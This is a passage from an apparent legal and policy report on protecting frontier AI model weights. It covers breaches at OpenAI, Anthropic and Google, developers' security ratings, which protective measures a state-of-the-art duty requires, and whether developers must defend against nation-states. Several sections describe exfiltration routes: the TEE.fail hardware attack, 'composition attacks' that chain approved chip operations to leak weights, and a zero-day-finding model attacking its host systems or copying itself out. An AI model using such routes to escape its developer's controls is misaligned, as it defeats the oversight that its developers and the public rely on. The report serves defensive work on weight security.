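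The objection does not help Anthropic much, because its own reports lead to nearly the same conclusion. Its standard excludes insiders with access to weight systems, so it does not aim for all of SL3, and it excludes states with novel attacks, so it does not aim for SL4. Because a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses in public, Anthropic's admissions are better evidence than the anonymous sources, and together they make the rating credible.

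The case is weaker for OpenAI, which has not published a comparable list of the attackers it excludes. The rating depends on the two anonymous sources and on the judgment of Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined security at both developers. Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need to stop a state such as China. Even so, OpenAI probably cannot reliably stop a determined state, since RAND considers that very hard for anyone, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI has reached SL3.

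The report also quoted Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA. According to Faisal, she thinks the developers' spending on security doesn't match what they say about the risks. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes her saying that the developers could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

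If Neuberger is right, these two developers have not adopted every available security measure worth its cost, and so would not meet a state-of-the-art duty. Vulnerability to China would not by itself breach the duty, because a developer could adopt all such measures and still be vulnerable. Neuberger does not identify the missing measures, but Rosen suggests cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access. Rosen accepts that this could slow model development, and wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies.

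Both companies appear to expect attacks by states, though their published frameworks do not promise to stop them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that they were recruiting from American intelligence agencies. These hires may improve security over time, particularly against spies inside a company. They also make it harder for either company to argue later that it did not foresee a state attack.

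### Known breaches

Outsiders have broken into frontier developers several times, and insiders have taken valuable secrets. The best-known cases show how a theft of frontier weights might begin, although no frontier weights were stolen in them.

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not announce it publicly, because it believed the hacker had acted alone and taken no customer data. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024.

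In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). According to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), the attack was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws. It does not establish that the researchers could have copied any weights, which would have meant getting past further defences. But SL3 is meant to stop a team of ten experienced professionals, and a much smaller team with an AI model managed the first step of breaking in.

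In April 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, the code that lets a program use a model. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip. The company cut off access within 90 minutes, and the contractors got neither weights nor customer data.

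Had they copied the weights, the company's quick response would have made no difference.

The clearest insider case is at Google, where the engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023 while he worked with Chinese technology companies. He pasted the material into a notes application and converted it to PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. The files concerned the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers, not model weights. An American jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Weights are harder to smuggle out this way because the files are much larger, but the case shows that an employee can keep taking valuable material for a year from a company with excellent security.

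### The record on weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. For frontier models, this still appears true a year later. The Financial Times report describes how vulnerable the companies are, and accounts of it mention no theft.

Less advanced or less closely guarded weights have leaked before. In October 2022, hackers broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company, and the models behind its image generator soon circulated online. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's first Llama model on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of a Mistral customer leaked an older model that the customer had received for early access.

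Only the first of these was a break-in at the developer. In the other two cases, people outside the company already had the file, which is a good reason to count copies held by customers and partners as part of the risk. All three cases became known because someone published the weights, whereas a foreign intelligence service would keep them secret.

The lack of known thefts is therefore weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If only one theft in five becomes public, a yearly risk of 5 percent leads to as few known thefts, on average, as a yearly risk of 1 percent would if every theft became public.

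A theft of weights might never become public. The developer might not notice it, or may have to tell only a regulator, as under the EU's Code of Practice, or nobody at all, as under California's law when no one is hurt. OpenAI's 2023 breach, which involved only discussions among staff, stayed private for more than a year.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Chinese companies did not have the latest American weights in 2026. They reportedly sent millions of requests to American services to imitate the models, and they would have had little reason to spend money on this if they already had the weights. But an intelligence service that had stolen the weights might not share them with companies, for fear of revealing the theft. The evidence is therefore consistent with either no thefts so far or one or two known only to the thief.

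### The developers compared

| Developer | Stated target | Excluded attackers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stop most non-state attackers and insiders without access to weight systems | Insiders with access to systems that process weights; states with novel zero-day chains | Reportedly at or just below SL3 (December 2026), assessed without internal access; METR tested its monitoring of AI agents |
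| OpenAI | Stronger controls for models with "High" capability; no RAND level | None named | Reportedly at or just below SL3 (December 2026); Hacktron broke in during a bug-hunting programme |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability | None named, but SL2 is not designed to stop organised crime or states | No known public rating |
| Meta | Prevent hacking and theft as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | None named | No known public rating |
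| xAI | Prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor" | States, by implication | No known public rating |
| Zhipu AI | General promise to protect unreleased weights (Seoul, 2024) | None named | No known public rating |

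## Which protective measures a state-of-the-art duty would require today

A state-of-the-art duty would already require almost any frontier developer to adopt six of the nine leading measures for protecting model weights. A seventh, confidential computing, has only recently become practical on AI chips, so a developer could still have good reasons not to use it in some places. The eighth, isolated networks, is proven for running finished models but not for frontier research. The ninth, hardware that holds weights and never releases them, does not exist yet.

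### Evidence for a rating

TeleTrusT's method places a measure on the three-step legal scale according to how widely experts recognise it and how well it has proved itself in practice. TeleTrusT's *"State of the art" in IT security* presents the guideline as a starting point that does not replace an assessment of the individual case. Model weights are an unusual case, so rating measures for them takes judgment.

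Official guidance is good evidence that a measure is recognised. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, but developers who follow it must inventory their assets and put "proportionate protections" in place for confidential weights. In the consultation, 80 percent of respondents endorsed the plan behind it. The EU's Code of Practice is more specific. Evidence that a measure is proven in practice comes from products on sale and from organisations that have relied on it for years. Experience with comparable secrets, such as banks' encryption keys, also counts, although weights are far larger and chips have to read them constantly.

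### Measures that specialists already accept

Multi-factor authentication and least privilege (giving people only the access their work requires) are the least controversial measures, but the login method still matters. *Technical Implementation Guidance* (Moulinos and Theocharidou, 2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, classes phishing-resistant methods such as FIDO hardware keys as "strong", approval prompts on a phone as "medium" and texted codes as a "last resort". Google began requiring hardware keys in early 2017 and reported the next year that none of its more than 85,000 employees had since lost a work account to phishing. Two keys at €50 each for 5,000 employees would cost €500,000, so no frontier developer could argue that they are too expensive.

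A register of copies applies ordinary inventory-keeping to a single file. Companies have kept inventories of their computers and software for decades, and many vendors sell tools that search a network for sensitive files and raise an alarm when one appears somewhere new. The European Commission's Code of Practice requires providers to register every device and location that stores weights. Temporary copies in the memory of thousands of chips come and go too quickly to register. For those, the Code requires providers to decrypt the weights only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory.

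Encryption in storage and transit is equally well established. Amazon's main storage service has encrypted every new file automatically since January 2023. But encryption does not stop an intruder who controls an account with permission to decrypt the weights, so its protection depends heavily on who can use the keys. Encryption also adds little protection if the developer leaves the keys on the same server as the encrypted weights, and hardware for protecting keys has been on sale for decades.

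### Measures at the state of the art

The programs that can read the weights are harder to rate, because each developer has to write its own. But Amazon has made a comparable design work on a very large scale. It built its Nitro servers so that its own staff cannot log in to the machines that run customers' programs and can only send them a limited set of commands. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Any company with the money can also hire specialists to review its code. Reviewed and restricted interfaces are therefore state of the art, though they are probably not yet common practice in AI research, where people expect to run whatever code they like.

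Limits on outgoing data range from simple to strict. Any firewall can block connections that nobody needs. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI blocked outside connections by default unless someone had approved them, and Anthropic slows its outgoing connections. Such limits are at least state of the art. A cap on the total volume is less common. To set one, a developer can compare how long a theft would take with how long the model will stay ahead of the open ones:

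*yearly cap < size of a usable copy ÷ lead in years*

Suppose a usable compressed copy is 500 gigabytes and the model has a lead of one year. Any cap below 500 gigabytes a year would prevent a thief from finishing the copy within that year, and a cap of 250 would leave some margin for better compression. The limit RAND suggests at SL4 for a two-terabyte model is much stricter, at 100 gigabytes a year. A developer could reasonably use this calculation to argue for a looser cap, provided that it applied to all sites combined.

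Such a cap does not suit a popular public service, which sends out far more text each day than the cap would allow. For such a service, the duty would require the developer to restrict which programs can send data and to investigate unusual traffic.

Two-person approval has long been used outside AI. The payment card industry's security standard requires at least two people to take part when staff handle unencrypted keys by hand, and many software companies require a colleague's approval before an engineer can change important code. Anthropic applies two-person approval to weights. Products that enforce it are easy to buy, and the main drawback is the wait for approval. The measure is state of the art for weights, at least for making new full copies, which should be rare. If the rule covered every small experiment, people would soon approve requests without reading them.

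Confidential computing is new to AI chips. Nvidia introduced it with its H100 chip, and Microsoft has rented out machines that use it since September 2024. Apple and Meta run some AI features on this kind of hardware so that their own staff cannot read what users send, and the same mechanism can hide weights from whoever operates the machine. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for typical language model requests on an H100. But a frontier model needs many chips, and the H100 did not encrypt the fast links between them, though newer Nvidia systems do. Many companies also still have trouble with attestation, which verifies that a machine is in protected mode.

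Confidential computing is vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the server. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment. They placed a device between a processor and its memory, extracted secret keys and used them to forge attestations, including for Nvidia's chips. Confidential computing is therefore much more useful against a remote intruder or a cloud administrator than against a technician who can open the server, so the developer still needs guarded rooms.

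Whether confidential computing is worth its cost depends on scale. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year running its models and would lose 5 percent of that capacity, or $500 million, by using confidential computing. If a theft would cause $105 billion of harm, as in the earlier example, the measure is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least about half a percentage point. A reduction of that size is plausible but hard to prove, so a developer could reasonably start with its most capable model. On this evidence, confidential computing has only just reached the state of the art.

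### Measures still partly or wholly in research

Whether isolated networks are state of the art has to be assessed separately for running a model and for changing it. In May 2024, Microsoft put GPT-4 on a network with no internet connection for American intelligence agencies. Google sells a version of Gemini for customers' own isolated data centres. Running a finished model in isolation is therefore state of the art, at least for a limited number of users. In 2025, Thiergart still considered it an open question whether companies could keep serving models at all at SL5, but RAND's data centre design of August 2026 suggests that they can on a small scale.

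Research is harder to isolate. Isolation can work with very large machines, since nuclear weapons laboratories have run supercomputers on closed networks for decades. But no developer has publicly reported doing its frontier research that way, and isolation would slow researchers who constantly change code and data more than those who run a fixed simulation. For frontier research, isolation still belongs to the state of science and technology.

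A state-of-the-art duty cannot yet require hardware that never releases the weights. *AI Security Priorities* treats such a tamper-resistant module as something for the field to "design and build", and nobody sells one. Because the Code of Practice refers to the forefront of research, a provider that follows it should keep track of this work, but it would not be in breach for lacking such a module.

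| Measure | Expert recognition | Proof in practice | Step on the legal scale | RAND level | Code of Practice, Appendix 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication and least privilege | Very high | Very high | Generally accepted; phishing-resistant keys are state of the art | SL2 | 4.1 and 4.3 |
| Register of all copies | High | High | Generally accepted | SL3 | 4.2 |
| Encryption in storage and transit | Very high | Very high | Generally accepted | SL2 | 4.2 |
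| Reviewed and hardened interfaces | High | Medium | State of the art | SL3 | 4.3 |
| Limits on outgoing data | High | Medium; low for caps on total volume | State of the art | SL3; physical limits at SL4 | 4.3, as output rate limiting |
| Two-person approval | High | High for keys and code, medium for weights | State of the art | SL3 | Not listed |
| Confidential computing on AI chips | High | Low to medium | State of the art, but only just | SL4 | 4.2, "as appropriate" |
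| Isolated networks for weights | High for the most dangerous models | Medium for finished models, low for research | State of the art for running finished models; otherwise state of science and technology | SL5; isolated computers are an option at SL3 | Not listed |
| Hardware that never releases weights | Medium | None | State of science and technology | None; RAND recommends developing it | Not listed |

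### What NIS2 spells out for cloud and data centre providers

Part of this list is already binding under NIS2. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) applies directly to providers of cloud and data centre services, among others. It would therefore cover developers that count as cloud providers and the companies that rent computers to them. ENISA published the non-binding guidance by Moulinos and Theocharidou to help these companies apply the regulation.

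| Subject | What the regulation requires | What it lacks for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Need-to-know, least privilege and separation of duties; multi-factor authentication where appropriate | A second person's approval before anyone copies the weights |
| Inventory | A complete, current list of services and supporting systems | A list of every copy of a particular file |
| Encryption | Protection for stored and moving data that matches how sensitive the data are | Protection while a chip is using the data |
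| Network | Separate zones, no unnecessary connections, logs of outgoing traffic where appropriate | A cap on how much data can leave |
| Staff | Background checks for roles that need them | A limit on how many people can reach the weights; defences against AI models that act as insiders |
| Suppliers | Contract terms on security, audits and incident reports, where appropriate | Any rule on who holds the keys to the weights |

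The European Commission based these requirements on general standards such as ISO 27001, so most of them describe the generally accepted rules of technology. It requires providers to use state-of-the-art authentication methods "to the extent feasible", and also refers to the state of the art for reviews of their cryptography. A provider that considers an optional item inappropriate or infeasible should document its reasons.

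The ENISA guidance adds useful detail but is only loosely suited to model weights. Moulinos and Theocharidou give an example scheme that classifies information as public, internal or confidential. A developer that adopted it unchanged would put its weights in the same class as its salary records. They recommend reviewing access rights at least once a year, whereas the Code of Practice requires access to weights to be checked every six months. Tools that detect data leaving the network appear only as an additional tip. The closest equivalent to two-person approval is their advice that assets should be moved to outside premises only with approval from authorised managers. They also warn regulators that demanding every piece of evidence in the guidance would be very strict.

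The regulation's list includes an open-ended requirement that a provider assess its own risks, choose suitable measures, compare the cost of each with the expected benefit and have its management accept the remaining risk. A cloud company would therefore have a weak argument that it had met its duty just by adopting the measures the list names. For a company that stores frontier weights, theft would be one of the gravest risks, so measures such as confidential computing can become necessary even though the list does not name them. But a regulator would have to show that the company had assessed the risk badly, which is harder than showing that it had skipped an item.

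### A model used only inside the company

Where the law covers internal models, the duty requires at least as much protection for them as for models on sale, because internal models are often the developer's most capable. The recitals of the European Commission's Code support this by calling for appropriate measures during development, before a model reaches the market.

An internal model is also easier to isolate, because it has no customers to serve. Suppose 3,000 employees use it and each receives 20,000 tokens a day on an ordinary computer outside the protected network. At four bytes per token, about 88 gigabytes would leave that network in a year, within RAND's SL4 limit of 100 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model. If the employees used AI agents heavily and each received a million tokens a day, they would reach that limit in little more than eight days. The developer would then have to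 let the agents work inside the protected network and send out only their finished results.

For the finished model, the duty would thus add a firm cap on outgoing data and probably an isolated network. It would drop controls that exist only because of customers, such as monitoring their accounts for attempts to extract the weights. The developer would not yet have to isolate all the research that produces the next model, but would have to apply the other measures to that research.

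### A model weaker than one anyone can download

The Code of Practice exempts such a model from its security commitment. Under a general state-of-the-art duty, proportionality would lead to nearly the same result, because confidential computing, caps on outgoing data and two-person approval would cost more than the small remaining risk justifies.

The developer first has to establish that its model is weaker than the open model. Commitment 6 does not specify how, but the European Commission's Code has a suitable test elsewhere, for deciding whether a new model is as safe as an older one. The new model must score no higher than the older one on benchmarks of general ability and of each relevant danger, with a margin for measurement error. If the developer used this test to compare its model with the open one, a model that was better at hacking would fail even if it was worse at translation.

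Some duties remain even if the model passes. If people can extract personal data from the weights, the GDPR still requires protection appropriate to that risk, which could be serious if the developer trained the model on customers' private records. The weights may also share a cluster with a stronger model, and a weak login there would endanger both. The generally accepted measures therefore still apply, and they cost little because the developer needs them for its other systems. If further training makes the model better than the best open one, the full list applies again.

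### Weights on a rented cloud

A developer that rents computers from a cloud company is still responsible for security, though the two share the work. The cloud company guards the buildings and the physical network, while the developer controls its own accounts, software and, ideally, encryption keys. The developer can rely on audit reports instead of some direct checks of the buildings, since few customers can send their own inspectors into every data centre.

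The duty also adds work on contracts with suppliers. Under the European Commission's regulation, a contract should cover matters such as background checks on the supplier's staff, prompt notice of incidents, subcontractors, and data removal when the contract ends. The UK government recommends that developers' cloud contracts support its security requirements. For weights, the contract should also specify who may open a server while it holds a model.

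Confidential computing is more useful on a cloud company's machines than in the developer's own building, because it protects the weights from people the developer did not hire and cannot supervise. A developer should need a strong reason to put its best model on someone else's machines without it. The contract with the cloud company still matters, because the company's technicians have the physical access that the TEE.fail attack requires.

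Physical isolation may be unavailable on an ordinary cloud because, as Moulinos and Theocharidou note, physically separate subnetworks are not feasible where software defines the entire network. If a model is dangerous enough to need physical isolation, the developer has to rent dedicated machines or move the weights elsewhere. The developer should also justify giving a copy of the weights to each additional cloud company.

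### A small company near the frontier

RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a security team of at least two dozen people, which would be at least 30 percent of the staff at an 80-person start-up with a very capable model. Because size is a factor under NIS2, the start-up could fairly object to hiring such a team.

The duty lets a small company choose different protective measures but gives it little room to protect the weights less. The European Commission's regulation allows a company that is too small to meet a requirement to take other measures that achieve the same purpose. For example, if it has too few people to separate conflicting roles, its managers can supervise the work more closely or it can keep more detailed logs. The Code of Practice lets small and medium-sized companies send less detailed reports and simplify their management structure, but its security commitment contains no exception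 for them.

A small company also has some advantages. It may keep the weights in a single place, and perhaps only five employees need access to them, so least privilege and a register are easy to maintain. It can hire an outside firm to watch for intruders at night, and rent confidential computing instead of building it. The duty would not require a large in-house team or some of the paperwork, but it would still require all six measures that apply to other developers. If the company still could not afford enough protection, it would have to let a better-protected host run the model or not train one that capable.

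### A model that can find zero-days

A model that finds unknown software flaws raises the risk in three ways. Whoever steals it gains a powerful tool for attacking others. Its existence suggests that attackers may soon have similar tools. The model could also attack the developer's own systems while running inside them.

The duty would therefore also require developers to strictly isolate the model whenever it works with code. The European Commission's Code already requires such isolation to reduce the risk that a model copies itself to outside systems. Physical limits on outgoing data would also matter more. A developer that relied on two layers of ordinary software would have to show that the same model could not defeat both.

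Providers would also need to install updates faster. The European Commission's regulation requires them to install security patches "within a reasonable time". A patch reveals where the flaw was, and AI can help attackers use that information to build a working attack. If attackers can do this within hours, waiting two weeks to patch a system that protects weights is no longer reasonable.

A developer with such a model should also use it to look for flaws in its own defences. Under the Code of Practice, automated reviews of the programs that can access the weights must be at least as thorough as the best the developer uses for other sensitive code. So if it uses its new model to look for flaws in its commercial software, it has to do the same for these programs. On TeleTrusT's definition, a tool that is not yet on the market cannot be state of the art, but a developer that already has the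 tool and can use it at little cost would find it hard to justify not doing so.

Timing matters most here because the weights already exist when the developer first tests what the model can do. The Code requires providers to estimate when they will reach the next level of risk they have defined, and the stronger defences should be ready by then. The duty still requires every measure on the ordinary list.

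### A list a regulator could check

For a model more capable than any that people can freely download, a regulator could treat these points as settled. Official guidance supports them, and the tools are widely available:

1. Everyone who can reach the weights, or the systems that control access to them, logs in with a phishing-resistant method.
2. Only people and programs that need the weights have access, and the developer checks this at least every six months.
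3. A register shows where every stored copy is, and an alert warns the security team if someone copies the weights to an unregistered device.
4. Strong encryption protects every stored or moving copy, and separate protected hardware holds the keys.
5. The security team has reviewed every program that can read the weights.
6. The network blocks outgoing connections that the work does not need and keeps logs of the rest.

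The next four points are judgments. A developer should meet them or explain in writing why its situation is different:

1. Two people approve each new full copy and each change to the programs that can read the weights. The case for this is strong, although the Code of Practice does not list it.
2. Where the model does not serve the public, a cap on outgoing data makes a theft take longer than the model's lead will last. The right figure is open to argument.
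3. The most capable models run with confidential computing, first of all on rented machines.
4. The most capable models that only staff use run on an isolated network.

Isolating all frontier research and keeping the weights in hardware that never releases them are not yet part of the duty.

A regulator should ask for proof that each measure works, since a court would examine its effect in practice. An inspector could check the register by searching randomly chosen machines for weights and comparing the results with it. For two-person approval, the log should include requests that the second person refused. If nobody has ever refused one, approval may have become a formality. Outside testers could check the cap on outgoing data by trying to send out a harmless file as large as the weights.

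### How quickly the list would change

Official lists change slowly. The NIS2 regulation of October 2024 replaced one from January 2018, so the earlier list lasted nearly seven years. TeleTrusT aims to publish a new edition every two years and makes smaller revisions in between. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's security chapter also suggested reviews about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

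Two years is reasonable for the six settled points. Encryption, registers and least privilege will probably still be on the list in ten years, though the best products will differ. The status of confidential computing could change much faster, because each new generation of chips may remove a reason not to use it. It could become a settled requirement within two or three years if developers use it successfully on whole clusters. Isolated research networks and sealed hardware depend on buildings and chip designs, so they are unlikely to reach the state of the art before the end of the decade.

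Measures can also suddenly stop being state of the art. If someone published a cheap attack that worked remotely on the protected mode of AI chips, confidential computing would become much less valuable that day. Such attacks should become more common as AI gets better at finding flaws, particularly in measures that depend on complicated software. A regulator that waited for the next edition of a guideline would be enforcing a measure that attackers already knew how to defeat.

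Developers' security practices have improved more slowly than their models. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and the reviews reported in December 2026 put two leading developers at or just below SL3. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that developers advanced no more than about one level in a year and a half.

The set of models the list applies to changes fastest. The European Commission's Code generally requires providers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, which would be a natural time to check the list again. Six months may still be too long for some changes, since a single open release can immediately remove the reason for the stricter measures on an older model.

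## Whether the duty extends to stopping nation-states

A state-of-the-art duty requires a frontier developer to defend its weights against foreign states that pose a real risk, but it does not require the defence to succeed. How strong the defence must be depends on whether the developer has to expect only a leading state's routine operations (RAND's OC4) or also its rare top-priority operations (OC5).

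### The argument in four premises

The case for a duty to stop states runs as follows:

1. The protection that the law requires rises with the risk.
2. States are likely to try to steal frontier weights, and a successful theft would do grave harm.
3. Measures that could stop them exist.
4. The cost of those measures is not out of proportion to the harm they would prevent.

The premise that higher risk requires stronger protection is the firmest of these, because the GDPR, NIS2 and the AI Act all support it. But even when the risk is very high, the security duty remains a duty of means, which requires appropriate measures rather than a guaranteed result. A duty to "stop" states can therefore only mean a duty to adopt measures capable of stopping them.

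The European security statutes that could cover weights contain no exemption for attacks by foreign states. American nuclear law partly treats defence against such attacks as the government's job. Since 1967, a federal rule has freed reactor operators from having to design their plants to withstand attacks by "an enemy of the United States". A developer might argue that the same should apply to weights, but the comparison is weak because a company can do far more to stop a spy from copying a file than to stop a missile.

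### Whether states would try

There is good evidence that states have a motive to steal frontier model weights. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen described the models as a danger to China but did not accuse anyone of using them against it. Still, an intelligence service that fears a rival's tool has reason to want a copy, if only to learn how to defend against it.

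Evidence of actual attempts is thinner. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". This had already happened, unlike many of the risks companies list in such filings. Some of these applicants may only have wanted a salary, since North Korea is known to place IT workers in foreign companies under false names to earn money. But once hired, such a worker could also steal files or give others access.

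States now have more to gain from stealing frontier model weights. In December 2026, Faisal reports, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, and that adversaries are already storing encrypted material to decrypt later. An intelligence service that stole a model capable of such discoveries might be able to repeat them. Few thefts would be more valuable to an agency with years of intercepted messages in storage, so a developer of such a model should expect to be among a state's top targets.

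The main evidence against this premise is that nobody has documented a state stealing frontier weights. This should lower a regulator's estimate of the risk somewhat, but the legal test is how likely a theft is, not whether one has happened before. A duty that began only after the first proven theft would come too late to protect the stolen model.

A more substantial objection is that stolen weights lose their value quickly. Open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. RAND's study of research ideas found that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, matching the performance of a model that took $1 billion of computing to train would take about $350 million a year later and $125 million after two years. Rivals can also imitate a model through distillation, without breaking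 in.

This objection works for a single theft but not for an intruder who stays. A state that spends a year getting into a developer's network gains access to the company. If it remains undetected for three years, it can take each new model as it appears, and open models never catch up with what it has. The objection does show that a developer needs to keep a state away from a particular model only until open models are as good.

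A state that cannot steal the weights may instead steal research ideas, which are harder to protect. This makes weight security less useful for keeping a rival state from catching up. The risk of stolen ideas matters less for immediate misuse, because someone who steals only ideas still has to train a model.

This premise therefore holds for a developer's newest and most capable models. For a model that open ones have overtaken, it fails.

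### Whether the measures exist

Several SL4 measures are already state of the art, including confidential computing in its current form. But even where the parts of SL5 exist, nobody has shown that they work together in a busy research laboratory. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or plan could "both fully utilize and defend" frontier AI against top-priority state operations. The difficulty is protecting weights while thousands of chips are reading them. A developer could protect a model very well by putting one encrypted copy in a guarded vault and deleting the rest, but the model would then be useless.

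One unsolved problem shows why. Under SL5, a chip runs only code that the developer has approved, so an intruder cannot add a program that copies the weights. But Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which an intruder combines approved operations. For example, one operation might compress a block of numbers, another might move it to a different part of memory, and a third might send out whatever is stored there. Each is harmless alone, but together they could leak the model. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two possible solutions:

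- A research design from 2024, called Ascend-CC, has the chip verify the sequence of tasks as well as the individual ones. It would require chip makers to change their products.
- A developer could allow only larger blocks of code that it has verified cannot leak data, either alone or in combination. This needs no help from chip makers but may make the software more complicated.

Even familiar security measures may not work in AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that monitoring tools that work in office networks may be infeasible at the speeds at which AI systems move data, and that deciding to contain an intrusion is harder when it means leaving expensive computers idle.

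Official recognition is growing, however. For a workshop in July 2026, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a government framework for data centre security. NIST's draft analysis of the same month carries out the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing. These efforts show that experts increasingly agree on what such security should include, but not that it works. SL5 for frontier research is still at the "state of science and technology" level of the legal scale.

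A developer still has reason to defend against states even if it cannot stop their strongest attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state makes one routine attempt a year with a 20 percent chance of success, and that there is also an 8 percent chance each year of a successful top-priority operation. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 26 percent. If the developer adopts measures that cut the success rate of routine attempts to 5 percent but do nothing against top-priority operations, the total falls by about half, to about 13 percent.

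The premise therefore holds for measures that would stop many state operations, but not for measures that would reliably stop all of them. A state-of-the-art duty requires the first kind wherever it is proportionate.

### The price of slower research

The biggest drawback of these measures is that they slow research, and no one has published a good estimate of how much. A developer must weigh that slowdown against the harm a theft would do to everyone, not only its own losses.

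The cost should also be measured for society, not just for the developer. If a developer's products arrive late and customers go to a competitor, the competitor gains the profit the developer loses, and society loses only the benefit of having the better product sooner. A developer's estimate will therefore usually exaggerate the cost to society, unless the customers move to a company with worse security.

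The strongest argument against security measures that slow research is that they can shrink a country's lead over a rival state by more than they protect it. Suppose a country's developers are nine months ahead and a theft would wipe out that lead. Suppose also that strict isolation lowers the yearly chance of a theft by three percentage points but slows research by 10 percent. Isolation then saves, on average, 3 percent of nine months, or about 8 days of lead a year, while the slowdown shortens it by about 36 days. On these figures, a country that cared only about its lead would be better off accepting the risk of theft.

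A theft would do more damage if the intruder stayed and took later models too, but the loss would have to be more than four times as large to change the answer. The answer could also change if theft were much more likely. If isolation cut the annual chance of theft by 15 percentage points, it would save about 41 days of lead and be worth the slowdown.

People who call for SL5 in order to win a race between states should therefore be more cautious about measures that slow research. The better argument for such measures is the direct harm a stolen model could do, for example in cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids. Extending the lead of the victim's country by a few weeks does not reduce that harm. A regulator that wants to require developers to isolate their research should have to show that this harm is severe or that theft is much more likely than a few percent a year.

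The case for isolating all frontier research is not yet strong enough, but many other measures against states hardly slow research. Keeping fewer copies of the weights, screening suppliers and moving encryption keys into protected hardware mostly cost money, which the largest developers have, and the expense is proportionate.

### When every developer falls short

Anthropic has stated that no frontier developer can currently stop the most sophisticated insiders and state attackers. A developer accused of weak security could argue that it was not careless because it did as much as anyone else in the industry.

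The classic answer comes from an American shipping case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the east coast when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had heard storm warnings by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Their owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply receivers.

Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to what is reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. An industry cannot set its own standard, and some precautions are so important that a court will require them even if everyone neglects them. He stressed that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable.

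European law reaches the same result more directly, because the state of the art does not depend on what most practitioners do. German courts apply a similar idea to product liability. In a 2009 case brought against a carmaker by a driver whose airbags had inflated without a collision, the Federal Court of Justice held that an industry's customary precautions can lag behind technology and therefore behind what the law demands. But it also held that a safer design is normally required only once it is ready for series production.

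Under that ruling, developers of model weights cannot defend neglecting a measure that they could buy or build with proven methods by showing that every other developer neglects it too, but they do not breach a state-of-the-art duty by lacking a measure that nobody has made work. A court could tell the two cases apart by asking whether organisations with comparable secrets use the measure. Intelligence agencies work in shielded rooms and banks keep cryptographic keys in sealed hardware, so a developer could not call either measure experimental, though it could argue that a particular version does not yet work for terabytes of weights.

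Custom can still be useful evidence of how burdensome a measure is. If a dozen well-funded companies have all rejected it, it may be more burdensome than outsiders realise. But this inference is only strong when the companies would bear the losses themselves, and much of the harm from a theft would fall on others.

The hardest question is how much of the present shortfall is avoidable. Some of it clearly is, since the three Hacktron researchers who broke into OpenAI did not have a state's resources. A developer's inability to stop China's best hackers should not excuse weaknesses that far less capable people can exploit.

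### Three forms the duty could take

The law has to specify what happens if a developer adopts every proportionate measure and a state could still steal the weights. There are three main options.

| Form of the duty | What the developer must do | If a state could still succeed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available effort | Adopt the best proportionate measures that exist | It may continue | The public bears a risk that it did not choose |
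| State of science and technology | Provide whatever protection research shows to be necessary | It may not train the model or keep it in use | It could halt frontier development wherever the law applies |
| Shared duty | Adopt the best measures and use the help that the government provides | It may continue if both have done their part | It depends on the government's ability and good faith |

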